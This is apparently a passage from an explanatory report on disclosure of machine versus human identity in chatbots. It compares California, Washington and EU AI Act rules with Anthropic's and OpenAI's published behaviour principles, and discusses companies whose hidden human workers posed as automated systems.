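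A company that uses hidden workers may deceive many more people than a researcher does, for much longer, and without an ethics board or a debriefing. It also has a weaker excuse. Researchers often need deception to measure the effect of a belief, but a company can make purchases for its customers without deceiving them. This holds even when customers get what they paid for, as Nate's did even if the allegations against it are true. It is therefore hard to see why a company's duties should be lighter than a researcher's. At a minimum, it should tell past users that people took part in their conversations and offer to delete the records.

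This argument rests on fairness and consent rather than harm, since nobody has shown that Joanna's users were worse off for talking to a person.

### What the law requires

Legislators first addressed bots that sell things, and later chatbots that offer companionship. The table covers rules about telling people they are dealing with a machine.

| Rule | Applies from | When people must learn that it is a machine |
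|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 1, 2019 | No general duty, but disclosure protects against liability for deceptive selling or campaigning |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | When a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | At the start and at least every three hours (every hour for minors) |
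| California's SB 1119 | July 1, 2027, for the rules on notice | Periodically during long sessions with a child |

Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* calls California's 2019 law the first of its kind in the United States. The law, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits hiding that a bot is artificial only when the intent is to deceive someone about the content of a message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. It does not prohibit a bot from pretending to be human merely to keep a lonely person talking. A bill to amend the law, California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

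The European Commission's *Article 50* is much broader, requiring providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

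The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the duty applies when an AI system holds a genuine two-way exchange with a person and communicates directly rather than through a human intermediary. It wants companies to interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

California and Washington regulate companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes bots used only for certain purposes, such as customer service or productivity. It also excludes stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions.

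These limits don't fit the evidence on disclosure very well. Most of Joanna's users told her something about themselves, although she did little but ask about their schedules. An automated Joanna might well fall outside California's definition. It might fall outside Article 50 too, because the Commission's guidance excludes systems that merely collect data or give automated responses. People may know that such a system is a machine, but they may also confide in it without being offered companionship.

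Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has no reasonable-person test, so it requires the notice whether or not anyone is likely to be misled. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked". The governor signed the bill on March 24, 2026 (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Oregon followed with SB 1546 on March 31 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Individuals can sue under both laws, and nearly all the new state laws require up-front disclosure (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

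California's SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, goes furthest in regulating what a chatbot tells children. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Default settings will limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the bill, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Experiments on disclosure to perceived machines have mostly involved adults, so they offer little evidence for or against these limits.

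SB 1119 deletes SB 243's requirement to remind known minors every three hours that a chatbot isn't human. According to GovBuddy, most Californian laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed. If the deletion does too, the reminders will lapse for six months before the new ones begin. The general duty to correct a misleading impression will remain.

A larger gap in Article 50 and the Californian and Washington laws is that none of them covers a human who poses as a machine. If a European drive-thru copied Presto's first system, in which software spoke to drivers while a hidden worker entered the orders, a notice about the AI would be accurate but incomplete, and it would strengthen the impression that no person was involved. When Asia typed romantic messages in Nairobi, no AI was writing to the users, so Article 50 would have required no notice. Laws against fraud or unfair trading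 might still apply to such services, but the disclosure rules cover only the first half of the first norm.

### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules for how their models should behave. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of Anthropic's: "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The rule applies even when Anthropic's model, Claude, is playing another AI character.

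The word "sincerely" makes an exception for fiction. If a user asks Claude to play a human detective and then asks the detective whether he is human, the user presumably wants the story to continue. Washington's law has no such exception for companion chatbots, so an operator there may have to stop a character from claiming to be human even when the user invented the character and knows it is a chatbot. Anthropic's version fits the argument from choice better because a user who asked for the fiction has not been deceived, but Washington's is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge what a user sincerely wanted.

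Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. This is more permissive than California's rule for children, and closer to the idea that both too much and too little reliance have drawbacks.

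OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), discourages behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. It also promises that users "can always access a transparent experience" through OpenAI's direct-to-consumer products. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles, though they must still follow its usage policies. Someone talking to an airline's chatbot built on an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that the promise applies.

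OpenAI's document restricts what the assistant reveals about other people, and Anthropic's has Claude refuse to help a business collect its users' data illegally. These privacy rules can govern only what the model does. The company's staff and systems determine whether a contractor opens a stored conversation, so a model can follow all its instructions and its users can still be wrong about who reads their conversations.
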